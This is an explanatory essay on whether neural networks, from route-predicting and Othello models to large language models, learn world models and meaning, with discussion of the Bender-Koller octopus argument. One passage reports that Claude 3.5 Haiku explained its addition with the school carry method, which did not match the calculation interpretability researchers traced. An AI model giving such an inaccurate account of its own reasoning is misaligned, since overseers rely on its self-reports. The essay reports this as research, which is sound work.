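A 1% chance of a detour at each step reduced the shortest-route network's success rate from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly two-thirds of routes would have had no detour. The network therefore seems to have recovered from very few detours.

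Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the networks' directions, using real streets wherever possible and adding new ones only when a route required it. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's own errors, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so a few isolated mistakes wouldn't explain the network's map.

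The test for routes to the same place is strict, because a network fails on a pair of routes if any step in a single sampled continuation gets more than 1% probability after one route but less than 1% after the other. This may be why the random-walk network scored only 50% on that test while handling detours well. The shortest-route network failed on everything except the task it was trained for, yet the probe succeeded 91% of the time, which shows how little one can conclude from a probe alone.

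The training data made a great difference. Random walks and random games include situations that a sensible driver or a good player would avoid, so a network trained on them also has to predict what is possible there. Shortest routes contain hardly any examples of recovering from a wrong turn. Like digit networks that rely on colour, the network trained on shortest routes learned a regularity that was enough for its training data.

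Changing the training task can also help. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several tokens ahead. This made a network's internal activity more similar after different routes that continued the same way, but it also encouraged illegal shortcuts. When A led to C, B led to D, and both C and D led to E, a small model trained this way also strengthened the link from A to D, although A didn't lead to D. The researchers added a penalty to keep predicted activity close to the network's actual activity a few steps later. They report more legal routes and better recovery from disturbances, including on the Manhattan data.

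### Orbits without a force law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to problems other than orbits:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. For new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

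The researchers then trained the same network further to output the force on each planet, but its answers were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit data found a different formula for the network's answers on each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which makes no physical sense. The same program recovered Newton's law from the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

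The comparison is somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the positions contain little information about that mass, which the formula uses and the comparison model received directly. But the distance can be calculated from the positions, and the network's answers didn't follow the inverse-square rule for distance either.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token, represented at first by a random list of numbers. Nothing in those numbers indicated which intervals were neighbours. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. Without accurate positions, the network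 couldn't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its training input to stop small errors from building up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get Newton's version, they also had to limit how far back it could look. For short time steps $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

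$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\Delta t^2}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,\mathbf{r}_t$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last one is the sun's pull. A network with a long context can fit a curve to many past positions and extend it, so it doesn't need to calculate the pull. With a short context it has too few points for that, and Liu and colleagues report that it came to represent forces.

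The original network's failure shows that nearly perfect prediction isn't enough to produce a force law, though it doesn't rule out that predicting sequences could lead to one. An ellipse is also real structure, and it applies to planets that weren't in the network's training data, but it doesn't describe the forces on them.

### Local rules in Othello-GPT

A network that represents the whole board may still not calculate it by a single general procedure. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that a GPT model trained on Othello used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent model of the world. One such heuristic might cover a single situation, such as that the disc on B4 flips when someone plays A4 and the discs beyond B4 are in a particular arrangement. A person would state one rule for trapping discs and apply it in every direction from every square.

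The order of the network's calculations also suggests that it has more than one method. If it always worked out the board and then the legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet the network apparently still used the board as well as these shortcuts, because editing its internal board late in the game changed the predictions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

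Vafa and colleagues (2025) also tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a small number of labelled games, and compared their answers for other games. A network that uses the board should give the same answer for two games that end in the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and a transformer that had never trained on Othello moves scored 0.71.

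In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the complete board. Its board often had some wrong squares but allowed the same legal moves as the true board. They conclude that the network often recovered "enough of" the board to calculate the next legal moves.

These results are compatible with the successful interventions. A network's activity can represent the board along with much else, such as the most recent moves, and further training may rely on any of it. The interventions show that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to predict moves, but the later tests suggest that the board isn't its main way of organising games.

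### Large language models

There is no complete description of the situation behind a large language model's training text, so researchers have to test the model on small tasks for which they know the right answer. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 paper used a puzzle about three people, A, B and C, in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so the same further statements should be possible after both. GPT-4 answered every puzzle correctly when the clues fixed all the seats, but it passed the test of treating equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. This second test used only the model's answers, so the failures could come from reasoning errors as well as from a poor representation of the seats.

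Evidence also comes from inside language models. Li and colleagues cite a study that found a geometric match between BERT's activity for colour words and a standard three-dimensional colour space. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that a map of the world can appear when researchers project a language model's internal numbers onto a suitable plane. Both findings concern which information is present in the models and don't, on their own, show that the models use it.

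Arithmetic is one of the clearer cases in which researchers have traced a calculation through a commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, placing it in the low nineties. The other uses only the last digits, and has a component that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95.

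Looking up stored sums would not require this division. The last-digit component works for any pair of numbers with those endings, and it was also active in texts that weren't written as sums, including a journal citation in which the year follows from the volume number. When someone asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation matched what people write about addition rather than the calculation that Lindsey and colleagues had traced.

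Their method replaces parts of the network with an approximation that is easier to read, and they say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku has also had post-training, so the result can't show what it would have learned from next-token prediction alone. The result does show that a large model uses general structure, though of a limited kind. Like Othello-GPT's board, the two paths are real and the model uses them, but they were enough for the task without being the full account a person would give. The question is therefore how much of what lies behind its text a network represents, and for which tasks, and correct answers are a poor guide to either.

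## Tasks on which the familiar wording is wrong

A correct answer is little evidence of how a model reached it, because the most common wording is usually also correct. An n-gram model and a geographer would both complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers therefore alter tasks so that the familiar answer is wrong, which helps them distinguish a model that applies a rule from one that follows familiar wording.

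Arithmetic in an unusual base is a simple case. In base 9, 25 + 37 is 63, because five and seven make twelve, which is one nine to carry and three left over. In nearly all text that contains this sum, the answer is 62. A model that answers 62 after being told to use base 9 has probably followed the familiar pattern, while one that regularly gets such sums right must be using the instruction.

### Altered tasks in 2023

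*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared language models' performance on familiar tasks and on altered versions of them, including arithmetic in unusual bases. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) represents such a task as a function $f_w: X \to Y$, where $x$ is the input, such as an addition problem, $y$ is the answer, and $w$ is the background conditions, such as the base. A system that has learned addition in general should still answer correctly when only $w$ changes. The survey reports results for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 such tasks.

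The models did much worse on the altered versions, whether or not the researchers asked them to reason step by step. The researchers also asked separate questions to check that the models had understood the new condition. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly and still did worse on the altered task, so misreading the instruction doesn't explain the gap. The survey concludes that the models often relied on narrow procedures that don't transfer easily.

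But the models mostly scored above chance on the altered tasks, which *Reasoning or Reciting?* takes as a sign of some general ability. People would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, so a gap between the familiar and altered versions isn't enough to show that a model is reciting, though it does show that the familiar version's score overstates how general the ability is.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that a model's accuracy also depends on how probable the right answer is as a piece of text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One such task is decoding rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png".

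A made-up example shows how next-token training could cause this. Suppose a coded sentence says "They adopted a cot", and the model has to choose between "cot" and "cat". By Bayes' rule, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{cot} \mid \text{code})}{P(\text{cat} \mid \text{code})} = \frac{P(\text{code} \mid \text{cot})}{P(\text{code} \mid \text{cat})} \times \frac{P(\text{cot})}{P(\text{cat})}$$

If the model's imperfect reading of the letters favours "cot" over "cat" by 20 to 1, but people write about adopting cats 100 times as often as cots, the odds of "cot" against "cat" are 20 × 1/100 = 0.2. The model therefore assigns "cat" five times the probability of "cot". Weighting the letters by how common each phrase is makes sense for predicting ordinary text, which is full of misprints, but it produces errors in a task that requires exact decoding.

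*Embers of Autoregression* argues that once we accept that the models are statistical next-word predictors, it becomes "remarkable" that they can decode rot-13 at all. It doesn't treat their errors on such tasks as proof that they have learned nothing.

### Languages described only in the prompt

The base-9 and rot-13 tasks are altered versions of tasks that are common in training text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) went further by testing models on languages invented for the study. The researchers described each language's rules in English, gave no sample outputs, and asked models to write in the language or translate into it.

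The study is a preprint and the first of two planned parts. It covers seven tasks in three families, and the researchers collected 50 outputs per task from each of five models:

- GPT-4o, from OpenAI (the paper's table of model details lists the older GPT-4 instead)
- Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba, with its "thinking" mode on, so that it writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers
- the same Qwen model with thinking off
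- OLMo-2-32B, in its post-trained version
- Llama-3-70B, from Meta, the only base model

The first family of tasks uses about 60 pairs of letters that are very rare in English, such as VF, PX and ZD. In one task, the prompt lists these pairs as the building blocks of a possible language, but the model is asked to write a story in English. In a second, the prompt lists the same pairs and the model is asked to write a story in that language. In a third, there is no list and the model is asked to write a story in English. If models used rare pairs only because they had appeared in the prompt, the first two tasks should produce about the same number of them.

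In the second family, every clause needs an extra verb marked with the ending -qw. One prompt describes this verb only as irrelevant to the sentence. The other adds that it should feel random and not be closely related to the main verb, so a valid sentence might begin "The sun rose studyqw over the horizon". This goes against a strong tendency in English for nearby verbs to be related in meaning.

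The third family consists of translations with an answer key. In the harder one, the model has to put "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." into a language of digits and punctuation marks. The prompt spells out every number as a word, so the digits in the answer don't appear in it. The rules give this result for the first sentence:

| English | Code | How the rules produce it |
|---|---|---|
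| her | 354 | 3 is a pronoun, 5 makes it female, 4 makes it possessive |
| mother's | 756 | 7 is a father, 5 makes it female, 6 makes a noun possessive |
| cat | 8 | 8 is a cat |
| was happy | 95! | 9 is "to be", 5 marks the past, ! marks a positive emotion |

A zero replaces each space and a dash ends each sentence, so the first sentence is 354075608095!- and the second is 3408607095#-. The digit 5 marks both female gender and past tense.

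Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether models could have found the answers in their training text. They searched eight public training collections, the largest with 4.6 trillion tokens, for phrases from the prompts and answers. The only match was for a paraphrase of one rule, about zero standing for a space, in an embroidery-software manual and a forum question about email links. They also used the collections as a very large n-gram model and gave it 12 prompts and partial answers from the two translation tasks. It predicted a token from the right answer only once.

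This check is strongest for OLMo because its training text was among the collections. The researchers can't rule out leaks for the closed models. During early testing, ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of a rule weeks later, but they consider it very unlikely that this affected their results.

### Results by model

The table gives the median for each model. Verb similarity compares the lists of numbers that represent two words, and is near 1 for words with close meanings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The translation scores measure how closely short runs of characters in the output match those in the answer key, from 0 for none in common to 1 for a perfect match.

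| Model | Rare pairs when asked for English | Rare pairs when asked for the new language | Verb similarity, "irrelevant" | Verb similarity, "unrelated" | Translation into letters | Translation into digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, thinking | 2.1% | 62.9% | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 56.6% | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, no thinking | 4.2% | 39.6% | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
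| OLMo | 0.6% | 70.7% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Llama, base model | 0% | 0.04% | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0 |

(The story figures for Llama and for Qwen without thinking come from raw output, which can include repeated parts of the prompt.)

In the story tasks, the four post-trained models used far more of the rare pairs when asked to write in the new language, so the presence of those pairs in the prompt doesn't explain the output. This is good evidence that the models follow the instruction, but it doesn't show that they wrote stories. The measure is the share of letter pairs that come from the list, so a model could score very well by copying the list in a random order. Nobody can tell whether a line like "XJ QV ZJ QP ZD FV QE" has a plot.

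The verb results show both the models' habit of following familiar wording and their ability to override it. When prompted only for an irrelevant verb, all five models produced verbs very close in meaning to the main one, as the researchers had predicted from the models' training on ordinary text. Similarity fell sharply when the prompt ruled out related verbs. The scoring is lenient, since it doesn't check whether the ending is on the right verb. GPT-4o once wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", which puts the ending "qw" on "loved" instead of on the irrelevant verb, "sleep".

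The models differed most clearly on the digit language. Only Qwen with thinking did well, though it matched the answer key exactly in only a few of its 50 attempts. Many of its errors were small. For example, it often left out the 4 that turns "she" into "her".

The answer key may also be too strict. According to the prompt, the exclamation mark "attaches to the verb stem directly". The stem is 9, so 9!5 is a reasonable way to write "was happy", perhaps better than the key's 95!. More than a dozen of Qwen's answers have the marks in that order, and none counts as an exact match. The researchers acknowledge that their keys aren't necessarily the only valid answers.

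### How far copying explains the translations

Zimmerman and colleagues compared the translations with random strings of characters. All five models beat the random strings on the easier translation, into letters, and the researchers count this as rule-following. But the comparison doesn't rule out copying. In this task, the model has to turn

"Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw. Marypq-gvijw qtoqw."

into

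"Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx."

Both versions mean that Mary spoke to her mother and her mother smiled. They share Mary's name and the stems of both verbs, so a model that returned the original sentence unchanged, as Llama did in several of its 50 outputs, would also do far better than a random string. The untranslated sentence would have been a better baseline, and without it the scores of 0.39 for Llama and 0.40 for OLMo are hard to interpret.

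Copying can't explain success with the digit language, because the prompt contains almost none of the symbols in the answer. Llama and OLMo both had a median score of 0 on this task. OLMo has scored 85.6% on a standard test of following instructions, so a good score there evidently doesn't guarantee success with rules this unfamiliar. Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that many standard tests don't measure the abilities they are meant to. They cite *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study in which models that did well on a set of school mathematics problems did worse after controlled changes to the problems.

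Qwen's success on the digit task is evidence of general structure, though not of meaning in the linguistic sense. The model has to substitute symbols according to a list that appears only in the prompt, then add the right endings in the right order. This is a general procedure, and no table of common sequences contains the result. But writing 8 for "cat" only requires finding the word in the list. It requires no knowledge of cats, and a nonsense word would work just as well, so a critic could fairly object to the paper's term "meaning-mediated abstraction".

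### The effect of "thinking"

The two versions of Qwen have the same weights, but the median score on the digit task was 0.65 with thinking on and 0.05 with it off. This is probably because the intermediate text breaks an improbable answer into more probable steps. A line such as "her = pronoun + female + possessive = 354" is much easier to predict from the rules than the whole string of digits, and once the model has written that line, it can use it to predict the final answer. If so, the model is still predicting one token at a time, but it is producing some of the context it needs.

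*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that models which reason in this way should no longer count as mere stochastic parrots, even if they don't fully understand the concepts involved. It says that the metaphor equates a model's output with a parrot's speech and has reached its limits. The argument is philosophical rather than experimental, but the comparison between the two versions of Qwen gives it some support, at least if "stochastic parrot" means a model that uses only surface co-occurrence.

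Familiar wording affects even the models that follow the rules. Most models scored lower on writing in rare letter pairs, which has only one main rule, than on the verb tasks, which have more rules but keep ordinary English words. Across the seven tasks, the best single predictor of a low score was that the output could contain no ordinary English. Zimmerman and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because there are few tasks and each is scored differently. The result fits the earlier finding that accuracy depends on the probability of the answer.

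### Which hypothesis the results refute

Zimmerman and colleagues test what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, which is that token co-occurrence and similar surface patterns can ultimately explain everything a language model does. They present their work as an existence proof, since one clear exception is enough to refute the hypothesis. Qwen's success with the digit language is a good candidate.

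They say they aren't concerned with the term "stochastic parrot" itself, only with a claim people often take it to imply, though their title is less precise about this distinction. The 2021 definition allows for probabilistic information of any complexity, so Bender could accept every number in the table and still maintain that the models have no access to meaning. The lead researcher, Julia Witte Zimmerman, writes that she agrees with a September 2026 article by Gebru and Bender that some of the current framing of AI serves financial and political interests.

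The paper also concludes that the strong hypothesis fails "even for base-model LLMs", but the evidence for this is much weaker. Llama used rare letter pairs slightly more often when asked to write in the new language than when asked for English, but a difference of that size would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Copying may explain the scores of its letter translations, and its digit translations were no better than random strings of the permitted symbols.

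In the verb tasks, Llama's similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.34, so it moved in the direction the instruction required. But 50 stories of 20 sentences should contain at least 1,000 marked verbs, and Llama produced only 68 in the first task and 131 in the second. Its output sometimes reflected the instruction, but the result doesn't show that it could reliably follow the rule.

Llama's failures are also ambiguous, because it may have had some ability that these prompts didn't bring out. As a base model, it continues documents rather than answering requests, and some of its outputs turned into homework assignments, grading rubrics or endless section headings. Zimmerman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues that found signs of instruction-following in models before any training on instructions.

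### Problems with no published solution

Researchers can also test models beyond familiar text by posing mathematics problems with no published solution. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Early scores on it were very low, which suggests that models couldn't simply recall the answers.

Some AI systems write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. When a system solves a new problem this way, that is strong evidence against the claim that it only repeats known text. A model can't repeat a proof that nobody has written, and a proof that only sounds right won't pass the checker. If a system makes many attempts and keeps the ones that pass, part of its success comes from the search and the checker, but it still has to produce a valid proof.

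Such successes are much weaker evidence about next-token prediction alone if the system has also had post-training. To find out how much each stage contributed, researchers would have to give the same problems to a base model and its post-trained version. The invented languages don't provide that comparison either, because the only base model Zimmerman and colleagues used comes from a different developer than the post-trained ones.

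## Whether learned structure is meaning

Qwen could write 8 for "cat" by following a list in its prompt, without any link between either symbol and an animal. A linguist who asks whether a model has meaning is asking about that link. The best-known argument that text alone can't provide it is in Bender and Koller's 2020 paper on natural language understanding, *Climbing towards NLU*. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute grew out of a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. The 2020 paper won an award, but researchers still disagreed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

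### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language. If $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, which are the things people use expressions to get across, then meaning is a set of pairs:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

One pair of expression and intent might be the sentence "Open the window!" and the speaker's wish that somebody open a particular window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Listeners do this by combining the words' conventional meaning with guesses about the speaker and the situation. An intent may also concern something abstract, such as a bank account, or something imaginary.

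A language model's training text contains expressions but not intents. Bender and Koller conclude that training on it can't teach the relation between the two, and illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see either island, but he is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

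The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. But B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about mangos and nails, so the octopus sends that. A accepts the reply because she supplies its meaning herself. When a bear later chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from the only things she has, some sticks, the octopus can't help her.

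Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots do much better, so the story has turned out to be a poor prediction of what text-trained systems will say. But the web contains plenty of advice about bears that a model can draw on. Two further thought experiments avoid this problem. In one, a model trains on a huge collection of Java programs, without their inputs or outputs, and then has to give the output of a new program. In the other, a model trains on English text and photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests seem unfair, but their point is that the training data lack what the tests require.

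### What the octopus has learned

By the working criterion, the octopus has learned a great deal. He can predict replies to messages he has never seen, and he has learned that "coconut" and "mango" occur in similar places. Bender and Koller themselves cite evidence that language models learn subject-verb agreement and parts of sentence structure, and they write that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning", in the sense that grammar also reflects something about it. They deny that the model has learned one particular relation. A person can accept their whole argument and still say that language models learn in the same sense that digit networks do.

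One of Bender and Koller's supporting steps does conflict with the evidence about learning. They consider the objection that, with enough text, the octopus might keep giving sensible replies forever. They answer that people constantly have new things to say, so he would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a network that adds on a 113-hour clock doesn't store an answer for every problem, and induction heads can continue sequences that nobody has written before. A finite set of rules can produce replies to endlessly many messages. Whether a text-trained model's replies eventually stop making sense is therefore an empirical question, and the argument has to rest on the missing relation.

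### Does the definition already contain the conclusion?

If meaning is by definition a link to something outside language, and the training data contain only language, it seems to follow at once that a model can't learn meaning from them. Bender and Koller expected the complaint that their definition settles the question. They say they made it as general as they could, and that defining meaning as a relation only between forms would leave out a core function of language, which is to convey intents. This is a good defence of the definition, because someone who could recite every fact about coconuts but couldn't pick one out from a bowl of fruit would lack something we expect of a person who knows the word.

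The argument also depends on the premise that a learner can't infer what its data leave out. The definition doesn't provide that premise, and learners often can make such inferences. Othello-GPT, for example, was trained only on lists of moves and came to represent a board. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. This is possible because gravity produced the movements, just as human concepts produced the text. They also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its data contained no zinc ions, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs.

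Othello also shows a limit of such inference. The lists of moves don't determine whether column A is on the left or the right, because a mirror-image board allows exactly the same games. The network can learn how the squares relate to one another, but not which square on a physical board is B4. Ordinary text is far richer than a list of moves, but Bender and Koller could say that it has the same limit. A model may learn how "coconut" relates to "palm", "milk" and "shell" without anything that connects the word to the fruit.

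### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill think this gap matters less than it seems. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although it refers to nothing, and "justice" although it refers to nothing they can point at. Even "postage stamp" is not tied to a particular kind of object. If a country issued stamps made of glass, or stamps that existed only online, we would still recognise them as stamps because people buy them to have letters delivered. On their view, known as conceptual role theory, a word's meaning depends mainly on how its concept relates to others. Most people understand "force" in roughly this way, since they know that it equals mass times acceleration but couldn't say what mass ultimately is.

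Text is full of such relations. On this view, a model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to get them delivered has acquired part of the concept. It also follows that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell whether it has meanings, because its training task and data can't show this. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes a similar position to Ellie Pavlick, who argued in 2023 that researchers should settle the question by studying models' representations rather than relying on thought experiments alone.

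The best answer to Piantadosi and Hill is that a whole web of concepts can be unattached to the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) looks for a basis for models' meanings in the inferences that words support rather than in direct reference, but accepts that even this theory requires some interaction with the world. A speaker has to be able to go from seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat", and from that sentence to a suitable action.

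Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others, but they concede that perception and action like ours may lead to the richest understanding. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. People likewise lacked part of the concept of water before they knew it was H₂O, but the word already had meaning. Both sides therefore agree that a text-only model lacks something, but disagree about whether what it learns is enough to count as meaning.

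Lupyan says that use is what counts, echoing a slogan usually credited to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that meaning is use. Bender and Koller reply that "use" here means people conveying intents to one another in the real world, not the distribution of words in a collection of text. Lupyan's preliminary tests suggest that these two kinds of use don't fully coincide. Base models could write implausible sentences, such as one in which a cat barks, but struggled to write meaningless ones on request. They seemed to gain this ability after a little further training on instructions.

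### What sentences reveal about their writers' beliefs

People mostly write what they believe, and this affects which sentences occur together. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that this effect can reveal whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second is true in every situation in which the first is true.

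The simplest case uses three sentences. Suppose a third of speakers believe John has no cats, a third believe he has one, and a third believe he has two. Each speaker picks a sentence at random from those he believes, then picks again.

| First sentence | Next is "John has a cat" | Next is "John has two cats" |
|---|---|---|
| "John has two cats" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "John has a cat" | 5/6 | 1/6 |

("John has no cats" never follows either sentence, because nobody who believes it would say the other two.) After "John has two cats", a speaker is as likely to say that John has a cat as to repeat himself. This is because everyone who believes the first sentence also believes the second. After "John has a cat", repetition is five times as likely as "John has two cats", because many of these speakers believe that John has only one. The theorem states that $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

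$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

where $p(xy)$ is the probability that a text begins with $x$ followed by $y$. Somebody who had never heard of cats could therefore discover from counts alone that "two cats" entails "a cat" and not the other way round.

Real speakers don't pick true sentences at random. They try to be informative without wasting words, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed. In a second model, a speaker is more likely to add a sentence the more information it gives and the less effort it takes. If $x$ entails $y$, then $y$ gives no new information after $x$, just as it gives none after $y$ itself. Only the effort matters in either case, so the odds of adding $y$ rather than stopping are the same:

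$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\text{, then stop})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\text{, then stop})}$$

Merrill and colleagues prove that this equation holds only when $x$ entails $y$. They estimate that applying it by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. A model would instead have to estimate the probabilities from what different sentences have in common.

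*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. On collections of everyday examples, the models' probabilities distinguished entailed sentences from others better than chance, and models that predicted text better also tended to do better on the test. But the test worked backwards, because entailed sentences were more likely to follow than the theory predicted. The researchers found that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows, for instance to explain something they have said. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them, whereas the theory implied at most about 0.005%.

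The reversal is a problem for the theory of speakers. It also weakens the reply to Bender and Koller, because the researchers needed human-labelled examples to learn which way to read the score. Word overlap may explain some of the success too, since an entailed sentence often shares words with the one before it. Bender and Koller cite a 2019 study in which BERT relied on such overlap to judge entailment and scored well below chance when the overlap was misleading.

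Critics could still deny that a model that learned entailment perfectly had learned meaning, because entailment is a relation between sentences. A learner can discover that "two cats" entails "a cat" without finding out which animals are cats. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen say that an ideal model encodes meaning in an "inferentialist sense", which is narrower than the relation that the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacks.

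### Borrowed reference

Most people who talk about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano never met him. They can refer to him because they belong to a community that has used his name since his lifetime. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued from this in 2024 that language models may refer to things in much the same way, since they train on what such a community has written. If so, the octopus could refer to coconuts even though he couldn't recognise one.

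Critics can answer that people borrow names only after learning other words in the presence of the things those words stand for. Bender and Koller cite research on joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Toddlers learned a new word from someone who was attending to an object with them, but not from someone who spoke from behind a screen. Bender, in *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, adds that once people have learned a language this way, they can use it without sharing a situation. A text-only model never learned any words this way. The critics' answer works if borrowing a name requires some words of one's own, but it is less convincing if a history of use is enough, and philosophers disagree about which is right.

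Others base reference on the function of a model's internal states. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) explains that, on such theories, what a state represents depends on the job that selection, learning or training gave it. That job also determines what counts as an error. For example, a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is in error because its job is to detect fires. Mollo and Millière argued in 2023 that language models can refer if they have the right causal history and function.

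It's hard to find states in a base model whose function is to track the facts, because training rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true. One could reply that tracking the facts is often the best way to predict the text, so some states may have acquired that function anyway. The case is easier to make after post-training in which people or programs reward correct answers.

### Programs that come with tests

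Bender and Koller make a concession about code that affects many current models. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, short checks that a program works. A test might check that a function called "double" returns 8 when given 4. This pairs an input with an output, so the training text contains some of the program's meaning. Bender and Koller accept that a learner has "partial grounding in addition to the form" if its developers have equipped it to identify and interpret the tests.

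Training on checked answers goes further, because the weights then depend on what the model's programs do when a computer runs them. The model doesn't need to recognise a test in its training text, since the developers have built the link between programs and their behaviour into the training. By Bender and Koller's reasoning, this should also count as partial grounding, but it covers only programs, so a model could become excellent at Java this way without getting any better at recognising a coconut.

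The argument in "Climbing towards NLU", like the 2021 definition of a stochastic parrot, covers only systems trained on string prediction. The paper also suggests that a model could learn some meaning from conversations annotated with whether the communication succeeded. People's ratings of a chatbot's answers are a rough version of those annotations. A chatbot with extensive post-training is therefore a different case from the octopus in the paper's thought experiment, which only listened to other people's messages before it cut the cable.

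### The digit network's link to the world

A digit network trained on MNIST learns from pairs of images and labels, so it has a link between a symbol and something that is not text. Although it has learned far less than a language model trained only on text, it might have a thin sort of grounding, by Bender and Koller's definition, that the language model lacks.

How thin the grounding is depends on the images. Bender and Koller count marks on a page as linguistic form, which includes a handwritten 7. A network that assigns it to the class 7 has connected two forms of the same symbol, much as a person can read out letters in a language they don't know. It hasn't connected either form to any group of seven things. Freeborn's example of a network that sorts 28-by-28 images into cats and non-cats is a better case for grounding, because the cat images show an animal rather than writing.

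It's also doubtful whether the network's output counts as language. The class 7 is one position in a list of ten, and it can't combine with other symbols to make a statement. Bender describes a language as a system of signs that pair form with meaning, and using it as a joint activity. A single output position isn't part of such a system until someone adopts the convention that it stands for 7. Freeborn would count the convention as part of the system if it is fixed in advance and applied automatically, as in a machine that reads cheques. On this generous view, the machine's ten labels are grounded but hardly amount to a language, while a text-only model has a great deal of language, possibly without any grounding.

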